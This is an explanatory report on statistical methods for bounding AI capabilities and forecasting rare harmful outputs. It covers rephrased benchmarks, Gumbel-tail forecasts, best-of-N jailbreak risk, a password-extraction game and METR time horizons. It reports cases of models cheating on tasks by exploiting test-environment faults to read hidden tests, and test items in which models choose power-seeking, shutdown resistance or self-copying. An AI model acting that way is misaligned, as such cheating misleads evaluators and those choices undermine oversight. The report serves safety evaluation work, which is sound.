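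Some of this variation does not come from wording. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test without changing anything, the estimated accessibility changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of questions, because the software that runs the models can produce different outputs from the same input. Guessing also inflates the last column for MMLU. With four answer options, a model that guessed at random on each phrasing would be right at least once in five phrasings on 76% of questions.

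Models with nearly equal averages can have quite different profiles. Access@5 and Reliable@5 ranked the two models in opposite orders in 53% of the 118 pairs whose mean accessibility differed by at most two points. Most of these reversals were small, and the gaps on both metrics exceeded two points in only 11 pairs. The largest reversal was on MMLU, where Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other in mean accessibility, but Llama-3.1 was 9.3 points higher on Access@5 and 10.0 points lower on Reliable@5. On BFCL, where guessing is much less of a concern, Qwen-3 1.7B beat GPT-5.4-Mini by 6.8 points on Access@5 and trailed it by 9.6 on Reliable@5.

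A change to a model can also move its average accuracy and its Access@5 in opposite directions. When six Qwen3 models reasoned at length before answering, their average accuracy on MMLU fell from 70.1% to 67.1%, while their Access@5 rose from 84.4% to 87.2%. An evaluator who saw only the drop in accuracy might conclude that an upper bound set for the earlier version still held.

### Equal accessibility as the worst case

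The 99% in the example depends on every question being equally accessible, which is not true of real models. Faghih and colleagues compared models of different sizes on MMLU, and mean accessibility averaged 67.7% across the nine models they used as starting points. If every question had that accessibility, Access@5 would be 99.6%, but the measured average was 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, mean accessibility averaged 40.8% across ten such models, which would give an Access@5 of 92.7%, but the measured average was 65.2%. Successes cluster on the easier questions, so extra phrasings help less than the formula implies.

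In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured this clustering directly. They altered benchmark questions with typos, extra characters, added context and paraphrases, then split the variance in correctness into between-question and within-question parts. In the 60% example, the within-question part is zero for the first model and all of the variance for the last. For real models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, it was at most about half, so the within-task correlation used earlier for repeated attempts was at least about 0.5 here.

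The simple formula is still useful as an upper bound because it errs on the high side. The function 1 − (1 − a)^k is concave in a, so among all profiles with the same average, the one with equal accessibility gives the highest Access@k. An evaluator who has shown that the average is at most μ can therefore conclude that the success rate over k random phrasings is at most 1 − (1 − μ)^k. With μ at 1% and five phrasings, this bound is 4.9%. If a user chooses phrasings that differ as much as possible, they are no longer independent, but the bound rises only to kμ, or 5%, as long as each one taken alone is still a typical phrasing.

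Neither limit applies to a user who already knows which phrasing works, perhaps because someone else published it. Even when the average is 1%, every question in the test could have a phrasing that works. A few failures don't rule this out for a given question. After seven failures in seven random phrasings, the 95% upper limit on a question's accessibility is still 35%. Trying more phrasings can only raise the share of questions answered in at least one phrasing, so that share is a lower bound on what rephrasing can reach. In their earlier study, Faghih and colleagues instead describe it as an approximate upper bound on a model's latent knowledge.

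Rephrasing a question is a more effective way to test for a capability than repeating it in the same words. In a smaller experiment, Faghih and colleagues gave four models five attempts at each question on three benchmarks, sampling the answers with some randomness. Spreading the attempts over five phrasings instead of one raised Access@5 by 1.1 to 9.7 points, and the gain was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed query shows a given behaviour, so estimates of it leave out the variation that comes from rephrasing.

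### Estimates from few runs

Researchers have long known that results are sensitive to wording. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) cites work from 2023 in which Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats, and Mizrahi and colleagues proposed averaging over many templates. More recent work examines how few runs an evaluator needs.

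Faghih and colleagues tested whether an evaluator could estimate a profile with only as many queries as one conventional run, by trying two phrasings on a random half of the questions. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 questions, the estimates of μ, Access@2 and Reliable@2 came within five points of their full-data values in at least 95% of random subsamples, for every model. Access@2 estimates were this accurate for only about half of the models on TruthfulQA (471 questions) and a fifth on MATH-500 (106 questions). Two phrasings per question are enough to detect dependence on wording in a large benchmark, but they provide little information about the best phrasing.

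In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many random rewordings of a whole test an evaluator needs. They run a reference model on 100 versions and find the smallest number that usually gives a mean and variance within 0.01 of the values for all 100. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many versions as the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so a smaller model could set a safe number for a larger one. Messing uses a small pilot to estimate how much of the error comes from questions, prompts and other choices, then projects which the evaluator should sample more. On MMLU, prompt wording contributed only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts.

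An average score can stay stable while results on individual questions change a lot, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The same cancellation limits what an evaluator can learn from the best prompt template. Maia Polo and colleagues fit a statistical model with a parameter for each template and each question to estimate the spread of scores over 100 templates with the computation of two ordinary runs. They interpret the 95th percentile of that spread as the performance an expert prompt engineer could achieve. But a template applies one wording to the whole test. If the last model in the 60% example responded to each template independently on every question, the 95th percentile over templates would be only about 68%, while a user who rephrased each question separately would still reach 99% within five tries per question.

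*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tests whether small models are good enough for routine steps in an AI agent. It argues against choosing the best phrasing after seeing the results, because the score then measures the search for a prompt instead of the model. Three of its 112 combinations of model, task and phrasing reached the required score, but none did once the study allowed for sampling error. This objection applies to claims that a model is good enough, but an upper bound on danger should include the effect of searching for a better prompt, because attackers will search too.

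### Beyond paraphrase

Paraphrases written by a language model may vary less than the wordings people type. For Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues found that the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points over six multiple-choice benchmarks, while the most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. They suggest that a language model's rewriting may make questions easier by standardising their language. Typos mostly lower scores, so they matter little for an upper bound, but a narrow set of paraphrases can also miss unusual wordings that score higher than the original.

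Faghih and colleagues rephrased English questions and left other languages to future work. They changed only the wording of each request and kept the system instructions, tools and scoring fixed, even on BFCL, which tests tool calls. The study therefore gives no estimate of what a model could do with a long document before the question, with different tools, or in a conversation where the user corrects its mistakes and breaks the problem into steps.

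The benchmarks require every phrasing to keep the same meaning, but users face no such restriction. Somebody who wants a result can add a hint, supply a missing fact or ask for half of the answer, all of which the checks on meaning are meant to reject. The benchmarks also do not test whether a model that refuses a harmful request in one wording will comply in another. Better scaffolding and further training can also increase what a model can do, even when the wording stays the same.

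## Forecasting rare harmful outputs from a few hundred queries

The users of a popular model together get far more chances of success than the few extra that one user gets by rephrasing a question. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations that cover thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries a day. An output that occurs once in a million queries would probably not appear in such an evaluation, but would appear about a thousand times in every billion queries.

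If 900 test queries produce no harmful output, the zero-success limit still allows 300 harmful outputs in 90,000 queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the risk in the larger set from how close the model came to a harmful output on each query in the smaller one. They mainly tested whether a model that normally refuses dangerous requests will sometimes answer them, but the method applies to any behaviour a grader can recognise, including solving a task.

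### Elicitation probability and deployment risk

Let x be a query, o an output that the model samples in response, and B(o) = 1 if the output shows the behaviour in question. The elicitation probability of the query is

p(x) = P[B(o) = 1].

A single output only shows whether the behaviour occurred that time. The elicitation probability also distinguishes between queries that have never produced the behaviour. A query that produces it once in 200 tries on average is much closer to being dangerous than one that produces it once in a billion.

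Suppose a deployed model receives n queries, x₁ to xₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among them, max p(xᵢ). It describes the most effective single query.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, or P[p(x) > τ]. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
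- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one harmful output if the model answers each query once, or 1 − ∏(1 − p(xᵢ)).

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two are negligible. If each of 100,000 queries has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, sending each query once has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful output. An evaluator who tried 1,000 of these queries once each would have a 99% chance of seeing no harmful output.

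Jones and colleagues forecast these measures by estimating the quantile Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They use Q(n) as the forecast of worst-query risk and 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ, as the forecast of behaviour frequency. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, using measured probabilities for ordinary queries and forecast probabilities for queries too rare to appear in the evaluation.

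### The Gumbel-tail method

With 1,000 evaluation queries, an evaluator can estimate Q(100) and, roughly, Q(1,000), but has no direct measurement of Q(100,000). The Gumbel-tail method extrapolates to it in five steps, with natural logarithms throughout:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p gives a higher score.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, use its rank to estimate the survival probability S, the share of all queries that score higher. The top score out of 1,000 stands for about one query in a thousand.
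3. Fit the straight line log S = aψ + b to these ten points by least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there is −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, which is the forecast Q(n).

Combining the last two steps gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.01. Then −log Q(n) falls from 6.9 to 4.6, a drop of one third. If the line continues, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

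| Number of queries | −log p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Because −log p shrinks without ever reaching zero, the forecast never exceeds 1.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. One is the Gumbel, for which log S is very nearly a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that drawing more queries and keeping the best is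 also a kind of optimisation.

That argument does not guarantee a straight line over the range an evaluator needs. Maxima from a normal distribution also tend towards the Gumbel type, but the normal distribution's tail bends slowly downwards. A normal distribution of scores fits the example's two measurements equally well, but it gives a probability of 0.085 instead of 0.13 at 100,000 queries, and 0.37 instead of 0.67 at a billion.

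### Tests on dangerous instructions

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries, all from one instruction. The researchers removed queries that contained the key term of the answer, since a real attacker would not know it. They split the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then compared the forecast from each evaluation set with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

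To avoid sampling millions of answers, they mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single computation using the model's word probabilities. For behaviour frequency, they used the probability of the key term alone, given the start of that sentence.

As a baseline, they used what they call the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set. This fit depends mainly on typical queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The table also includes a test on misaligned actions.

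| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous instructions | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous instructions | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous instructions | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The forecasts of worst-query risk for dangerous instructions were within one order of magnitude of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. For the longer step from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

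These misses were small in absolute terms, under 0.02 on average, because the chance of producing one exact sentence is tiny. Forecasting one in a billion instead of one in a million matters only if people will use the model many times.

Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error on worst-query risk from 2.0 to 1.3, but barely changed the log-normal method's error. For behaviour frequency, averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets halved the error, so much of the error came from which queries happened to be sampled. A developer with only one evaluation set cannot do this averaging.

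### Sampled answers and misaligned actions

The probability of one fixed sentence can badly understate the risk, because a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted the answers that contained the key term anywhere. They kept only cases where no query in a first sample of 100 had an elicitation probability of 0.5 or more, because a developer who had already found such a query would not need a forecast.

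The forecast's average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the evaluation gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of about three. When the highest elicitation probability was below 0.5 in the evaluation but above 0.5 in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This figure does not count false alarms.

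The number of samples also limits when the method can be used. With 100 answers per query, the smallest nonzero probability an evaluator can record is 1%, and a query with no successes has no usable score. The researchers raised the number of answers to 500 for substances where fewer than ten queries had produced a success. If a model never shows the behaviour on any query, there is no line to fit, and the evaluator has only the zero-success limit. The method is therefore most useful for skills that a model already shows occasionally.

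The test on misaligned actions covered ordinary use, in which developers adapt a model to different jobs with a system prompt (a set of standing instructions). Some system prompts might make bad choices more likely. The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, from sales to medicine, and combined them with 107 two-option questions. In each question, one answer meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying the model's own files elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the tested model chose that answer.

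The Gumbel-tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. Many of these forecasts were easy because the model already preferred the bad answer under some system prompt in the evaluation. When it did not prefer the bad answer under any of those prompts, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, and the Gumbel-tail method's advantage mostly disappeared. Jones and colleagues also caution that a model's choices between two written options may not reflect how it acts when its options are unrestricted.

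### Why the forecast is not an upper limit

The Gumbel-tail forecast of worst-query risk was too low in 34% of the tests on dangerous instructions and 24% of those on misaligned actions, far more often than the 5% expected of a 95% upper limit. The log-normal forecast was too low in 72% of the tests on dangerous instructions. Jones and colleagues give each forecast as a single number and list uncertainty estimates as future work.

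Such an interval would be wide. Even if the tail is exactly straight and the best possible method is used, estimating its slope from ten scores leaves a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, if the score rose up to a third slower or faster than estimated, the probability at 100,000 queries could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.21. That range ignores the error in the measurement at 1,000 queries.

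Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would forecast too low half the time, so theirs leans cautiously towards overestimates. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, traced part of this bias to how the method converts ranks to survival probabilities. It assumes that a new query has a 1 in m + 1 chance of exceeding the highest of m scores. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the true chance is lower by a factor of about 1.8. The fitted line therefore overstates how common high scores are, which makes the forecasts too high on average.

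This accidental margin shrinks as the evaluation grows, because the line doesn't have to extend as far. In the test on misaligned actions, with 90,000 deployment queries, the share of forecasts that were too low rose from 17% with 100 evaluation queries to 28% with 1,000, even though the forecasts became more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a bias that varies with the sample size and the shape of the tail is not a reliable safety margin. They recommend making the forecast accurate and then deliberately adding a margin.

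Another concern is how far the forecast extrapolates. Jones and colleagues had to measure the true risk to check their forecasts, so they tested deployments only up to about 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. They expect the line to extend that far, but nobody has checked.

### Queries the sample does not represent

The method assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. This was true in the experiments because both sets were random subsets of the same 100,000 queries. Even then, the evaluation may miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 10,000 is of a kind especially likely to elicit harmful outputs, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 90,000 will almost certainly contain some. When the sample contains none, the ten highest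 scores all come from ordinary queries, and the line extrapolated from them doesn't account for the rare kind.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts on real prompts were too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. They took messages labeled toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. On one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude, although it extrapolated to only about eight times as many prompts.

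These results probably differ from the earlier ones partly because real users have many different purposes and styles. Jones and colleagues had a single model write all the queries for a substance from one instruction, so the most effective queries probably resembled the next most effective. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, make the related criticism that the power law may describe how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, a line that fits one set of prompts may not fit another.

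The forecast error can be much larger when evaluation and deployment prompts come from different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum built a game in which a model must keep a password secret while users try to extract it. When they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the other families, the squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also proved that, if the deployment is large enough, two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. A close overall resemblance between test queries and real ones therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast, because the forecast depends on the rarest queries.

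Jones and colleagues also assume that users do not adapt. They model 100,000 deployment queries as independent random draws. But an attacker can revise each query based on earlier results, and may find in a few hundred tries a query that random drawing would take millions to find. In the worked example, the worst of 100,000 queries succeeds 13% of the time, so anyone who learns of it and sends it 20 times has a 94% chance of at least one success. Developers could instead search for the worst query themselves, but Jones and colleagues note that this search may get stuck or turn up failures too rare to ever occur in use.

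Finally, the sample has to extend far enough into the tail to reveal its shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily an evaluator can misjudge whether it does. Zhou scored the toxicity of text that a small Qwen model produced with and without noise added to its inputs, and estimated the tail index, a number that indicates which of the three types a tail belongs to. With 2,000 prompts, the noise appeared to change the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 the change was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test on the top 100 scores of the smaller sample did not detect the problem, and the Gumbel-tail method uses only the top ten. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type instead of estimating the index, but ten scores are too few to check that assumption.

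Zhou's larger sample gives the assumption some indirect support. After converting toxicity scores to log-odds, Zhou could not distinguish the tails of two models' scores from the Gumbel type. Two other models had slightly lighter tails, so a straight line would give estimates that are too high for them. However, these were scores for single outputs, not elicitation probabilities.

### Measuring smaller probabilities

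Any forecast of this kind must start from accurate elicitation probabilities, and several groups have since found more efficient ways to get them. Before Jones and colleagues, the Alignment Research Center had worked on a simpler problem in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, estimating the probability that a randomly drawn prompt leads a model to produce one particular word or word fragment.

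Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, criticise using one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm and instead estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and apply importance weighting to the outputs instead of to test items. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of direct sampling.

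Their direct sampling shows how much a single attempt can miss. They put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most probable answer, and 74% harmfully at least once when 10,000 answers were sampled for each. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 18%. Harmless-looking rewrites of the requests often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

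Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their rewritten requests (the evaluation set) to forecast the chance that any of the remaining 70% (the deployment set) would exceed a given risk. The forecasts were close, but the test was fairly easy. The rewrites were 25 versions each of 309 original requests, so almost every request in the deployment set had other versions in the evaluation set. The deployment set was also only slightly more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

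Pernice and Aranguri likewise use a less safe version of a model, but blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often a harmful request succeeds on the blends that comply often, then extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, this was as good as direct sampling at identifying the requests the model would sometimes answer, with up to 30 times fewer samples. The trend they extrapolate is empirical, and they warn it may not hold elsewhere.

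A developer may also want to know how many requests eventually succeed when attackers repeat each one many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success rates of different requests, measured over a small number of attempts. If the distribution has parameters α and β, the share of requests that have not succeeded after N attempts shrinks roughly as N^(−α). With an α of 0.5, making a hundred times as many attempts cuts that share to a tenth. An attack that succeeds less often on the first attempt can therefore overtake another after many attempts if its α is higher. The forecast depends on the shape of the curve near zero, where a small number of attempts gives the least information.

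### Training a model to be predictable

More precise probabilities do not help if the evaluation contains no example of the queries that matter. Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecaster can predict a model's behaviour on rare queries if its behaviour on common queries carries little information about it. They therefore propose changing the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, forecast the model's behaviour on the deployment set from its behaviour on the evaluation set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

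In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that changed the model very little cut it by a factor of 3.2. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it offers no protection against a kind of attack nobody has thought of.

A more accurate forecast does not by itself make a model safer. Schwarzer and Niekum normally restrict training so it cannot improve the forecast by raising the risk. When they removed this restriction in the password game and kept the same split throughout, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing a password rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

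## METR's time-horizon suite and its shortage of long tasks

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, extrapolates from short tasks to long ones. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure to express AI capabilities in human terms.

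Each time-horizon estimate comes with a 95% interval, and the top of the interval can serve as an upper bound. If the method's assumptions hold, the true horizon should exceed this bound in only about 2.5% of evaluations. But for the most capable models of 2026, the bound is longer than any task in the suite.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR released the current suite in January 2026 as *Time Horizon 1.1*. It has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. These include 66 very short tasks, 157 tasks from HCAST (a collection of programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity problems) and the five research tasks of RE-Bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the task lengths are set. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one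 very slow attempt than the ordinary mean is. For the rest, it uses expert estimates or times recorded during quality checks.

A model usually attempts each task eight times, though METR now describes six runs per task as its procedure. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR set out the curve it fits to these results. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

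P = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = β(ln h − ln t).

METR estimates the two parameters, h and β, separately for each model. When t equals h, x is zero and P is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Since e^(−x) equals (t/h)^β, the same curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

The 80% horizon is the length at which P is 0.8. At that length, (t/h)^β must equal 1/0.8 − 1, or 1/4, and therefore

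80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β).

This result holds only for natural logarithms. METR writes "log" without specifying the base, but it gives the same formula for the 80% horizon, so it must be using natural logarithms.

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.6. With that slope, the curve predicts 20% success on tasks of about 120 hours and 5% success on tasks of more than 1,600 hours. Nobody has tested tasks that long, but the calculation shows that a limit on the 50% horizon does little to rule out occasional success on much longer tasks.

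Retrying can also raise the success rate above 50% on tasks near a model's horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. A user who retries and can recognise a correct result could therefore eventually complete about two thirds of these tasks.

METR fits the curve by finding the values of h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as independent and as a single task.

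The interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap, a procedure that simulates rerunning the evaluation with different tasks. METR draws families at random from its suite, with replacement, until it has as many as the suite contains. Some families appear several times, and on average 37% do not appear at all. METR then draws tasks within each chosen family and attempts within each chosen task in the same way, and refits the curve. The interval is the middle 95% of the horizons produced by many repetitions.

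### Five tasks of 16 hours or longer

Short tasks give little information about a long horizon. With Opus 4.6's slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should pass 98% of one-minute tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon should pass 99%. To tell these models apart, an evaluator needs tasks that take many hours. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. Only five of them take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours.

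Five tasks on their own give only a loose bound on the success rate. Even if they were a random sample of tasks of that length, five failures would leave an upper limit of 45%, the same as for biology in the earlier example. If the model solved even one of the five, the limit would rise to 66%, and the evaluator could no longer rule out a success rate above one half.

The fitted curve also uses results on shorter tasks, but very different horizons can still produce similar data. With a slope of 0.6, a 12-hour horizon implies a 46% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a 60-hour horizon implies 69%. That is a difference of about one success on five tasks, or about six on the 26 tasks between eight and 16 hours. If a model either always or never solves a given task, chance in which 26 tasks the suite includes could easily shift the count by five.

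Adding long tasks lowers the upper limit on a model's estimated horizon. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the number lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose only from 4.8 hours to 5.3, but the upper limit fell from 21 hours to 12, or from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The gain was short-lived, because later models could do most of the added tasks. The table gives the results for three of them.

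| Model | Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | about 12 hours | upper limit about 60 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Standard | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

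METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite, so it reported Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least" 16 hours. But the confidence interval extends down to 8.5 hours, so 16 hours is not a lower bound at 95% confidence. Mythos Preview has a longer estimated horizon than Opus 4.6 but a slightly lower upper limit, so the upper limits can't be used to rank the models. Both upper limits are about twice the length of the longest task, so they depend on the curve keeping its shape where there are no data.

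### Whether cheating counts as a success

Cheating raised a different problem in METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected it more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In some intermediate submissions, the model included code that exploited a fault in the test environment to reveal hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

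METR normally counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring what a model has shown it can do properly, but a model that cheats on a task may also be able to solve it without cheating. Counting the attempt as a failure can therefore make the estimate too low, which is the dangerous error for an upper bound. Counting every cheat as a success avoids this error but gives an estimate of over 270 hours, far outside the suite's range.

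Discarding the attempts left several of the most informative long tasks with no data, and the upper limit then rose to 11,400 hours, almost six years of full-time work. Evaluators could get better information by closing the loopholes and running the tasks again. METR had already removed or rewritten some tasks in January because they were easy to exploit.

METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, because OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The upper bound behind this safety judgment therefore came mainly from evidence outside the suite. OpenAI supplied part of that evidence and had the right to review the report before publication, although METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

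### What stays fixed in the bootstrap

The interval covers sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of task families, tasks and attempts in the evaluation. METR considers this the most important source of uncertainty, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. But every resample uses the same type of curve, the same human times and the same pool of tasks, so the interval does not account for errors in any of them.

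METR's March 2026 study varied several of these choices. It focused on Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, so its estimate depended most on the modelling assumptions.

Failures on very short tasks raise the estimate for long ones. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been easy. A steep logistic curve predicts almost no such failures, so even a few make it fit the data badly. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% reduces the log-likelihood, the quantity METR maximises, by 6.9, ten times the reduction for a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. A flatter curve reduces this penalty but also predicts more successes on long tasks.

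METR demonstrated the effect by changing all failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Although this made Opus 4.6's record strictly better, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Those figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.92, which gives the following success rates:

| Task length | All results as recorded | Short failures changed to successes |
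|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The two curves cross at about five hours. Improving the results on tasks of a few minutes therefore lowered the predicted success rate on 30-hour tasks by 12 percentage points, without any new evidence about long tasks. This makes the estimate an awkward basis for an upper bound, because it can fall when a model does better.

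A mistake in METR's code had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the fitting procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too flat. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

METR also tried eleven alternatives to its standard curve. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, others made the fit less sensitive to individual results, and four fitted the curve's shape to the data. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, well below the published 12 hours.

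Most of these changes lower the estimate, and METR found that the resulting estimates generally stay within the published interval. But this does not confirm the upper limit of 60 hours, because the comparison tests the curves only on tasks in the suite. A curve that predicts those tasks well may still be wrong about tasks longer than 30 hours.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned another of the model's assumptions, that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, but close to a straight line elsewhere. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although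 both are tenfold increases. The new estimates predicted held-out results better than the standard ones. For long tasks, which determine the upper limit, the result is fairly favourable to METR's straight line, but only over lengths for which tasks exist.

### Choosing the tasks and the scaffold

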